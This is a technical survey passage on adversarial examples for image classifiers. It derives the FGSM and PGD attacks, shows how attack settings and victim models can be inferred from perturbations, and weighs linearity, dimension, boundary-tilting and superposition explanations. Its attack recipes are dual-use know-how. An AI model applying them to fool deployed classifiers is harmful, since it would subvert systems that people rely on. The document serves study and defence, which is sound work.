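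Sparsity is also the attribute that matters least for transfer. Yao and colleagues connect the two results through the input gradient. If two models have similar gradients, an attacker computes similar perturbations from them. These perturbations are likely to fool both models and are hard for a parser to trace to the model they came from.

The parser does much worse outside the conditions it was trained on. Its accuracy drops quickly on architectures missing from the training data. A parser trained on one attack works best on similar ones, with ell_∞ gradient attacks forming one group, ell_2 gradient attacks another, and NES and ZO-signSGD a third. Training on a mixture of attacks helps with every attack except SquareAttack. Victim models trained on adversarial examples were also harder to identify, perhaps because their input gradients are smaller. The results don't establish that parsing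 would work on an unfamiliar attack, or on large modern models, since all the victims are fairly small convolutional networks.

### Why the adversarial example reveals less than δ

The information about the victim is in δ, and that information is harder to find once δ is added to a photograph. At a radius of 8/255, no value changes by more than about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the photograph's values can cover the whole range. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) compares the two by energy, the sum of the squared values. A photograph with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has about 250 times the energy of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. Photographs also vary from one example to the next for reasons unrelated to θ.

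Yao and colleagues put a denoiser, a network trained to separate δ from the image, in front of the parser and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose from 66.62% to 83.20% for PGD at 8/255, and from near chance to 64.46% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes small perturbations.

A larger radius makes δ easier to find in x′, as the figures for ell_∞ PGD on ResNet9 show.

| Radius | From x′ | From estimated δ | From true δ |
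|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 50.54% | 76.43% | 96.02% |
| 8/255 | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| 12/255 | 76.65% | 89.73% | 94.91% |
| 16/255 | 75.58% | 86.95% | 91.28% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to parse. This holds for parsing from x′ up to a radius of 12/255, but accuracy from the true δ falls as the radius grows. Part of the decline between 12/255 and 16/255 may come from the step size. The attack takes ten steps at every radius, but each step is one sixth of the radius at 12/255 and one eighth at the others. In a separate test at 8/255, larger steps made parsing slightly easier. FGSM takes only one step, and accuracy from its x′ rises steadily with the radius, from 60.13% at 4/255 to 90.16% at 16/255.

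### The mark that ε leaves on δ

Before any clipping to the valid range, each entry of the FGSM perturbation δ is ε or −ε wherever the gradient isn't zero, so changing ε rescales δ without changing its signs. Accordingly, accuracy from the true FGSM perturbation varies little, staying between 96.82% and 96.94% at all four radii.

PGD computes a new gradient after each step, so increasing the radius can change the perturbation's pattern as well as its scale. Yao and colleagues trained parsers on PGD perturbations of one radius and tested them on perturbations of the same radius and of others. Accuracy was highest when the training and test radii matched, and fell as the gap widened. The features of the victim model that the parsers learned therefore depend on ε. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the change in scale and how much from the change in pattern. Dividing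 each δ by its radius before parsing would remove the difference in scale, so any remaining loss of accuracy would come from the pattern.

Finding ε from the true perturbation is often easy. If an ell_∞ attack uses its whole budget, the largest absolute value in δ is ε. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) tested how well a network can identify the attack and its radius together. They used FGSM, ell_∞ PGD, ell_2 PGD and ell_∞ SquareAttack at four radii each, plus a universal patch, which gives 17 classes and a chance level of about 6%. They attacked an undefended ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, and kept only the successful attacks.

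Their network predicted the correct class from the true δ 99.4% of the time. Average accuracy from x′ alone was 54.84%, and it varied widely between training runs. They then made a simple estimate of δ by compressing x′ as a JPEG and subtracting the result from x′. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation, so the difference contains a trace of δ. Accuracy from this estimate was 85.05%.

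Most of the remaining errors involved small radii. When Nicholson and Emanuele added ell_2 PGD attacks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to those at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, accuracy with the JPEG estimate of δ fell to 72.11%, while accuracy with the true δ was still 97.18%. They suggest predicting ε as a continuous number instead of choosing it from a list.

### Recovering the perturbation itself

An estimate of δ can be close to the true δ in pixel values and still miss the part that fools the model. When Gong and colleagues trained a denoiser only to minimise pixel error, its recovered images were an average ell_2 distance of 9.32 from the originals, but the victim model gave the recovered image and the original the same label in only 42.80% of cases. They then added a training term that rewards matching predictions, along with cropped and recombined training images. The average distance rose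 to 13.04, and agreement rose to 85.71%. When they added the estimated δ to the benign image, the victim model gave the result the same label as the real adversarial example 80.43% of the time.

The improved denoiser also worked on AutoAttack, which was not in its training data, with 94.58% agreement on the benign label. Agreement fell to 36.29% when an attacker who knew about the denoiser designed perturbations to survive denoising, at a radius of 20/255.

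Thaker and colleagues recover the image, the perturbation and the type of norm together. They model x′ as G(z) + Dc. G is the generator of a GAN, a network trained to produce realistic images, and z is the input from which it produces the benign image. The columns of D are example perturbations, grouped by image class and by norm, and c contains their weights. The algorithm adjusts z and c in turn until the sum matches x′, and the group with the large weights indicates the norm. They prove that a version of the algorithm converges to the correct answer if the generator can produce the benign image, its activation function is smooth and the error meets a condition along the algorithm's path. They conjecture that the last condition holds in practice.

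*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks the adversarial example x′ again instead of estimating δ. It uses FGSM or a multi-step version to raise the loss for the wrong label that the model now gives. This moves the image away from the wrong class, but not necessarily back to x. Four years earlier, Gong and colleagues considered re-attacking x′ but objected that it needs extra assumptions and might not recover the true perturbation.

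### Different attackers, the same perturbation

Even the exact δ may not identify the attacker. In the three-input example, the ell_∞ attack depends only on the signs of the weights. An attacker who believes the weights are (1, −3, 4) computes the same δ as one who knows they are (2, −1, 0.5).

Choi and colleagues prove a broader result for linear victims. They describe an attacker by a model of the victim, a limit on the perturbation and an objective, which correspond roughly to θ, the norm ball and the loss that A maximises. For any observed attack, an investigator can fix any two of these and still find a value for the third that makes the attack optimal, so a single attack is consistent with a set of possible attackers.

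They also tested how much an investigator who knows the benign inputs can infer about an attacker from many attacks. Their method finds an attacker whose perturbations match the observed ones. They score each part of the answer from 1 (as good as knowing the truth) to 0 (no better than the starting guess), or below 0 if it is worse than that guess. When the victim model was linear, the inferred attackers reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, but the score for the perturbation limit fell from 1.00 with two input values to 0.07 with 16, even though the method was given partial information about that limit.

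Results were better when the victim was a quadratic model, because its gradient varies with the input and so each attack adds information. On synthetic data, the scores for the limit and the objective were close to 1. The attacker's model of the victim remained hard to recover, with a score of about 0.5 for 12 input values. Increasing the number of attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely helped.

The parser of Yao and colleagues identifies the victim model much better, but its task is easier because it chooses from a few known values for each attribute, after training on labelled perturbations from every candidate model. Choi and colleagues try to recover the numerical parameters without such examples.

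A defender may not need the exact parameters. On pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, Choi and colleagues recovered almost nothing about the attacker's model of a linear victim. Training the victim against the inferred attacker still gave 95–97% of the improvement from training against the real one.

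## The first-order approximation and the best perturbation for each norm

In the three-input example, an attacker with an ell_∞ budget needs only the signs of the weights. A linear score is a sum with one term for each pixel value, so the attacker can choose the best change to each value separately. The same calculation, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights, gives the fast gradient sign method.

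### The linear case

A perturbation adds w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d to a linear classifier's score w·x. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score, and no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. Each product w_iδ_i is then at most ε|w_i|. It reaches that value when δ_i is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every entry gives

δ = ε sign(w) and w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

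No other perturbation within the bound raises the score more, because every term is already at its maximum. To lower the score, an attacker uses −ε sign(w). With w = (2, −1, 0.5), the ell_1 norm of the weights is 3.5, so the attack in the earlier example lowered the score by 3.5ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues write m for the average absolute weight and n for the number of inputs, and give the largest change as εmn. This is the same quantity, since ‖w‖₁ = mn. (Their paper prints the perturbation as sign(w), without the factor ε that the result needs.)

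### From weights to gradients: FGSM

A deep network's loss isn't a weighted sum of pixel values, but an attacker can approximate it by one close to x. Let g be the gradient of J(θ, x, y) with respect to x. The first-order approximation is

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·δ.

Only g·δ depends on the perturbation, so the attacker has the linear problem again with g in place of w. The solution is

δ = ε sign(g),

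which is FGSM, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. The attack needs only one gradient, so it costs little more than a single training step on the same image.

In the three-input example, g ≈ (−0.46, 0.23, −0.12), so FGSM at ε = 0.4 gives δ = (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4). The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.32, but it rises by 0.53 because the loss curves upwards. The perturbation is still the best one in the ball because, in logistic regression, the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. For a deep network, both the predicted rise and the direction of the perturbation can be wrong.

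A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen label t instead of raising the loss for the correct one, so the sign flips:

δ = −ε sign(∇_x J(θ, x, t)).

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the effect of this change on the logits. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if that class is the label used in the loss. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, an untargeted attack pushes the logits in the direction (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), which lowers the first and raises the other two. An attack aimed at the third class pushes them in the direction (−0.665, −0.245, 0.910), which lowers the second logit as well. Without the minus sign, the targeted attack would move the image away from the target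 class.

### The best perturbation for any p

Under an ell_1 or ell_2 bound, all the pixel values share one budget, so a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. Hölder's inequality limits what the attacker can achieve. For any g and δ,

g·δ ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ell_q norm is the dual norm of the ell_p norm, with q = 1 for p = ∞, q = 2 for p = 2, and q = ∞ for p = 1. Since ‖δ‖_p is at most ε, the predicted rise in the loss can't exceed ε‖g‖_q.

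The attacker can always reach this limit. When p lies strictly between 1 and ∞, the best perturbation has the entries

δ_i = ε sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

The perturbation δ has ℓ_p norm ε. Because p(q − 1) = q, each |δ_i|^p equals ε^p |g_i|^q / ‖g‖_q^q, and these terms sum to ε^p. The gain is the sum of the products g_i δ_i, which is ε‖g‖_q^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1) = ε‖g‖_q.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this formula in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* and showed that it becomes FGSM as p approaches infinity. The table applies the formula to the gradient g = (3, −4, 0).

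| Bound on δ | Dual norm | Best δ | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ell_∞ | ell_1 | (ε, −ε, 0) | 3ε + 4ε = 7ε |
| ell_2 | ell_2 | (0.6ε, −0.8ε, 0) | 1.8ε + 3.2ε = 5ε |
| ell_1.5 | ell_3 | (0.445ε, −0.791ε, 0) | about 4.5ε |
| ell_1 | ell_∞ | (0, −ε, 0) | 4ε |

An ell_∞ attacker changes every value with a non-zero gradient by ε. An ell_2 attacker changes each value in proportion to its gradient, and an ell_1 attacker changes only the value with the largest absolute gradient, by ε. For the same ε, the loss rises most under ell_∞ because the ell_∞ ball contains the other two.

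The best perturbation isn't always unique. If g were (4, −4, 0), an ell_1 attacker could change the first value, the second, or both by half as much, gaining 4ε in each case. Under ell_∞, any change to the third value within the bound has no first-order effect because that entry of g is zero. Lyu and colleagues leave such values unchanged by setting sign(0) = 0.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) applies the general formula to fast adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that take little compute to generate. Under an ell_∞ bound, an entry of δ jumps from ε to −ε when its gradient passes through zero, even if the gradient barely changes, whereas with a finite p above 1 the entry passes smoothly through zero. The paper also states that the exact optimal δ must satisfy the formula with the gradient taken at the perturbed image, x + δ, instead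 of at x.

### Why many small changes add up

Under an ell_∞ bound, adding pixels to an image adds terms to w·δ without increasing the size of δ. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, all 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 8/255. The worst-case perturbation changes each term by about 0.0003. All the changes have the same sign, so the score moves by 0.96.

Random noise that adds ε or −ε to each value changes every term by the same amount, but about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is 0.01 × ε × √3,072, or about 0.017. The worst-case shift is therefore √d ≈ 55 times the typical random one. A random shift exceeds four standard deviations (0.07) in the harmful direction about three times in 100,000. The chance that random signs match the worst case in all 3,072 positions is 1 in 2^3072, or roughly 1 in 10^925.

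For ell_inf attacks, the worst-case perturbation changes a linear model's output about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as much as a typical random-sign perturbation of the same size. This ratio is largest, at √d, when all the weights have equal magnitude, and falls to 1 when only one weight is non-zero. Weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero give about 0.8√d, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072). For ell_2 attacks, the ratio is about √d whatever the weights are, because a random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w.

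*From Approximation to Emergence* calls this calculation the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples aren't numerical accidents. The calculation also explains Szegedy and colleagues' finding that strong random noise did far less harm than a smaller computed perturbation.

### FGSM in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Because this model is linear, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the ell_∞ ball of radius ε. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary MNIST images and rose to 99% at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

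They then attacked two classifiers for all ten digits, again at ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. That radius applies to images preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't on the 0-to-1 scale.

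"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports that training a maxout network on random noise gave it little protection against FGSM examples. After training with ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, the network still misclassified 86.2% of them. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, it misclassified 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise works poorly because it changes any fixed weighted sum by zero on average, so the network rarely encounters the harmful directions.

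### The argument that linearity is the cause

The case that Goodfellow and colleagues make for linearity as the primary cause has four parts:

1. A linear model with enough inputs has adversarial examples, because the effect of a perturbation of fixed ell_∞ size can grow with the number of inputs.
2. Neural networks behave almost linearly. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units partly because near-linear networks are easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly where the sigmoid is close to a straight line.
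3. If networks are nearly linear, a perturbation computed from a linear approximation should fool them, and FGSM does.
4. The rival explanation at the time, extreme non-linearity combined with overfitting, doesn't explain why different models often give the same wrong label to the same adversarial example.

Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network behaves much less linearly because its units respond strongly only near particular points. When the maxout network and the model compared with it were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

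The RBF network was also less confident when FGSM fooled it. At ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST examples, but its average confidence on those examples was only 1.2%. Training a model to represent the distribution of the digits themselves didn't help (97.5% error), and neither did using an ensemble of twelve maxout networks (91.1% error).

FGSM's success is good evidence that one linear step is enough to fool these networks. It is weaker evidence that linearity is the primary cause, because other properties could also make the gradient large or place the decision boundary close to the data. The premise that networks are nearly linear can also be tested, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes it based on experiments.

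### Ordinary activations grow too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the dimension argument covers only the second term of the sum w·x + w·δ. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, both w·δ and w·x grow in proportion to d. For example, if each pixel becomes a 2×2 block of copies, each with the original weight, the attacker can change the score by four times as much. The score is also four times as large, so the ε needed to change the label stays the same.

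They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, adding a little noise, and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an ell_2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so increasing the number of pixels more than 50-fold had almost no effect on how visible the perturbation was.

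The objection holds when the extra pixels repeat a signal the classifier already uses, as in an enlarged digit. But if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the pixel values, positive and negative terms in w·x largely cancel, so the ordinary score grows only in proportion to √d. The worst-case shift still grows in proportion to d, so the attacker gains from the extra pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional linear problem without adversarial examples. Their images have 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change the predicted label of a black-sided image, the attacker has to turn the right half grey. To cause a confident error, the attacker has to turn it white, and the image then belongs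 to the other class. This example refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) describes when a linear classifier is safe in this way. It compares the learned weights w with the weights w* that determine the true label. If the attacker may not change the true score w*·x, the largest possible change in the learned score is ε times the dual norm of what remains of w after subtracting the multiple of w* that makes this norm smallest. For w = (2, −1, 0.5) and w* = (2, −1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0, 0.5), so an ell_∞ attacker can shift the learned score by only 0.5ε, compared with 3.5ε without the constraint. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the learned weights are a multiple of the true ones, so the remainder is zero and the attacker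 cannot change the learned score.

They also object that fooling a linear model on MNIST takes a clearly visible change that resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, while GoogLeNet's perturbations are invisible and look like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues considered the MNIST pattern hard to recognise, so the two groups partly disagree about how to interpret the same image. Lyu and colleagues also found recognisable shapes in the ell_2 perturbations of a sigmoid network. When they magnified the perturbations tenfold, a 2 turned into a 7, a 3 into an 8 and a 6 into a 5. The difference between the MNIST and GoogLeNet patterns may therefore come from the dataset as much as from the model.

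Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt towards a direction of low variation without changing many labels, but the tilt brings it closer to the data. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it reduces the distance to the boundary from a point along the high-variance direction to less than a sixth of its original value. In their experiments with support vector machines, strong regularisation, which favours small weights, limited the tilt.

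Boundary tilting explains how two linear classifiers of equal accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, which dimension alone can't explain. But the analysis covers linear classifiers, so it doesn't establish that tilting is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. The literature remained divided on the role of linearity. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, reports both Tanay and Griffin's finding that the linearity hypothesis doesn't generalise and later work that again supports a role for linearity.

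### How gradients grow with image size

The weights usually get smaller as the input gets larger. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that standard training starts from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d, which keeps a unit's ordinary output at about the same size however many inputs it has. The worst-case shift ε‖w‖₁ is a sum of d terms proportional to 1/√d, so it grows in proportion to √d rather than d. Enlarging an image from 32×32 to 256×256 pixels multiplies d by 64 and the worst-case shift by 8.

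This also answers Tanay and Griffin's objection for untrained networks. As the dimension increases, the attacker's effect grows while the ordinary output stays constant, so the ratio of the effect to the output increases.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for randomly initialised ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. It holds for every ell_p attack if ε is proportional to d^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel value the same at every image size. The dual norm of the gradient is proportional to d^(1/q − 1/2), so its product with ε is proportional to d^(1/p + 1/q − 1/2), which equals √d because 1/p + 1/q = 1. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks.

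One experiment tested whether training removes this growth. CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and convolutional networks were trained at each size. After ordinary training, the ell_1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the larger images were easier to attack. Training on PGD examples weakened the trend and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy on unaltered images had begun to fall. That accuracy was the same at every image size.

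These results fit with Tanay and Griffin's experiment better than they first appear to, because both groups enlarged images without adding much information and found that a suitably regularised model was no more vulnerable at the larger size. More inputs give an attacker more values to change, but how much that helps depends on the weights that training produces. Across the CIFAR-10 networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained by various methods, the average gradient norm almost completely predicted vulnerability at a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range. This supports the first-order account of how small attacks work, but does not explain why trained networks have such large gradients.

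### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the fundamental mechanism behind adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity among the proposed causes, along with the shape of decision boundaries in high dimensions, large singular values in the weight matrices, and reliance on features that predict the label well but change easily under small perturbations.

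The most direct new evidence on dimension comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They started from high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the larger versions contain real extra detail instead of copied pixels. They trained 192 networks on three datasets, using four architectures and either no defence or one of three defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it classified correctly.

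Attacks generally became easier as resolution increased. On photographs of vegetable seeds, attacking an undefended classifier built on CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, required a mean squared change of 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 pixels and 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400. The typical change per value therefore fell by a factor of 3.2. The number of values, d, rose 39-fold, so a change proportional to 1/√d would have fallen by a factor of 6.2. The comparison is imperfect because CLIP resizes every image to 224×224 pixels, so the encoder's input stayed the same size as the attacker's grew.

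The same work weakens a family of explanations that rely on geometry alone. These theories hold that if each class of images spreads smoothly through the unit hypercube, almost every image lies close to a decision boundary, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as dimension rises. With these volumes, one theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative. The work leaves open whether the effect of dimension comes from high-dimensional geometry combined with the data or from the network architecture.

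Salvatore and colleagues propose a different geometric cause, the high dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class, as opposed to the images that really belong to it. They started from random noise, sampled images that a network labels with at least 90% confidence, and estimated how many dimensions the samples fill. The estimate for a standard CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 of 3,072, while natural images of one class fill about 20 at most. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a short step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional regions correlated with greater robustness, but the causal argument relies on a simplified model with ellipsoids.

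Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature disturbs the readings of others. With three features in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart, raising one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can combine many such disturbances. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found that superposition is enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings, and they present it as a complement to other explanations (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025).

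Superposition is compatible with the linear calculation, because interference between two features is a dot product. It would help explain why an attacker can get such a large sum from a network's weights. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. For ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, they report only that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy models.

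## Where the first-order approximation fails as the radius grows

The FGSM formula uses the gradient at the benign image for the whole distance to the edge of the norm ball. The gradient can change along the way, and a larger radius leaves more room for it to change. An exact expression for the loss therefore needs another term:

J(θ, x + δ, y) = J(θ, x, y) + g·δ + R(δ).

R(δ) is the error of the first-order approximation. If the loss is smooth and δ is small, R(δ) is about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. H describes how the gradient changes as each pixel value changes. As δ is scaled up with ε, the predicted rise g·δ grows as ε, while this error grows as ε².

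### A full step that overshoots

Suppose that an image has two pixel values and that a perturbation changes the loss by

F(δ) = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 5δ₁².

The gradient at the benign image is (2, 1), so FGSM moves to (ε, ε) and the approximation predicts a rise of 3ε. The error is −5ε².

| ε | Predicted rise | Error | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
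| 0.6 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | −3.2 | −0.8 |

At ε = 0.4, FGSM raises the loss no more than it does at ε = 0.2. The ball contains a better point, (0.2, 0.4), where the loss rises by 0.6, but FGSM misses it by changing the first pixel too much. At ε = 0.8, the FGSM image has a lower loss than the original image.

The error doesn't always hurt the attacker. In the three-input example, the loss curved upwards and rose by more than predicted.

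### Projected gradient descent

PGD replaces the single long step with several short ones and computes a new gradient before each. (The name comes from minimisation, although this attack raises the loss.) It works as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α. Under an ell_∞ bound the step is α sign(g), and under an ell_2 bound it is α g/‖g‖₂.
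4. If δ is now outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point in the ball. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

For the ell_∞ ball, projection means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For the ell_2 ball, it means multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ when ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, which shortens δ without changing its direction. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) is in the ell_∞ ball, so the ell_∞ projection leaves it unchanged. Its ell_2 norm is 0.5, so the ell_2 projection multiplies it by 0.8 and returns (0.24, 0.32). Attackers usually also clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.

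The table shows three steps on the two-pixel loss, starting at δ = 0 with step size α = 0.15 and ell_∞ radius ε = 0.4.

| Step | Gradient | δ after the step | δ after clipping | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.15, 0.15) | 0.34 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0.30, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.45 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0.15, 0.45) | (0.15, 0.40) | 0.59 |

The second step overshoots the best value of δ₁, which is 0.2. The new gradient has a negative first entry, so the third step decreases δ₁. After three steps the loss has risen by 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.6 and well above FGSM's 0.4. Further steps would move δ₁ back and forth between 0.15 and 0.30, and a smaller α would bring it closer to 0.2.

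The step size α limits how far one step can move a pixel value, while ε limits how far the value can end up from where it started. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested their models with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 50 steps. Fifty steps of 2/255 could move a value by 100/255, but the projection keeps the total change within 8/255. They repeated the attack from ten random starting points, because each run relies on local information and can miss the highest loss in the ball. The full test needs 500 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

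### Following a network along a line

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between the two cases, the logits are exactly a linear function of the image plus a constant. The network therefore divides pixel space into regions, and this function changes only at the borders between them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found every such border on the straight line between two images. Along the line, the input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so a simple division gives the point where it reaches zero. These points cut the line into pieces. The algorithm then repeats the calculation within each piece for the next layer, and so on through the network. This covers the whole line, whereas testing a finite sample of points could miss some borders.

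One study drew lines from test images to FGSM examples that changed the predicted label, and to randomly perturbed images at the same distance. The FGSM lines had many linear pieces, so the images and their FGSM examples did not share a linear region. These lines also typically had more pieces per unit of distance than the random ones. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two datasets, the median ratio of FGSM to random was 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line had fewer pieces than the random one.

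Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece of the FGSM line. They found an average error of more than 250% and conclude that their results falsify the core assumption of the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found a similar difference between directions when they measured the error in the loss itself. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the first-order approximation was much less accurate for FGSM perturbations than for random ones of the same size, both for a standard ResNet-18 and for one trained on PGD examples. The error fell when they set some entries of a perturbation to zero, which reduces its ell_2 norm but leaves its ell_∞ norm at ε.

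These experiments refute the claim that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in one linear region. They are also strong evidence against the weaker claim that the gradient stays nearly constant between them, at least in the networks tested. One-step attacks still work on ordinary networks because the loss only has to rise enough to cause a misclassification, even if the linear model predicts the size of the rise poorly.

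A large change in the gradient can leave the first-order prediction of the loss exact. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and (1, 2.5) along the rest of the line to (ε, 0). The gradient changes by 250% of its original length, but the loss still rises by ε, as predicted, because the change is perpendicular to the step.

### One step is enough on random networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that one gradient step changes the output's sign. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

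f(x) = (1/√k) (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)).

Here k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. The entries of each weight vector w_i are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, and each a_i is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has ell_2 norm √d, so its entries have a root-mean-square value of 1. The predicted label is the sign of f(x).

With high probability, f(x) is at most a moderate constant, and the length of its gradient is also about constant. The second derivative in any direction is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a distance r along the gradient, the linear part of the change in f is therefore about r, and the error is at most about r²/(2√d). For d = 3,072 and r = 1, the error is less than 1% of the linear part if constants are also ignored. A step of constant length, about 1/√d times the length of x, is enough to change the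 sign of f. The linear approximation can break down only at distances comparable to √d, the length of x.

Bubeck and colleagues prove two versions, each with its own assumptions:

- For a smooth activation function, ψ must not be constant, and neither ψ nor its derivative may change arbitrarily fast. The width k must grow more slowly than exponentially in d.
- For ReLU, k must be at least a constant times d log² d, and less than roughly exp(d^0.24). ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so this proof bounds the change in the gradient directly.

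An earlier proof by Daniely and Schacham covered ReLU networks with far fewer units than inputs, but it needed several gradient steps. The cases of ReLU networks with about as many units as inputs and networks of exponential width remained open. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues add that the direction a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k would work in place of the gradient. This direction gives a universal perturbation because it doesn't depend on x.

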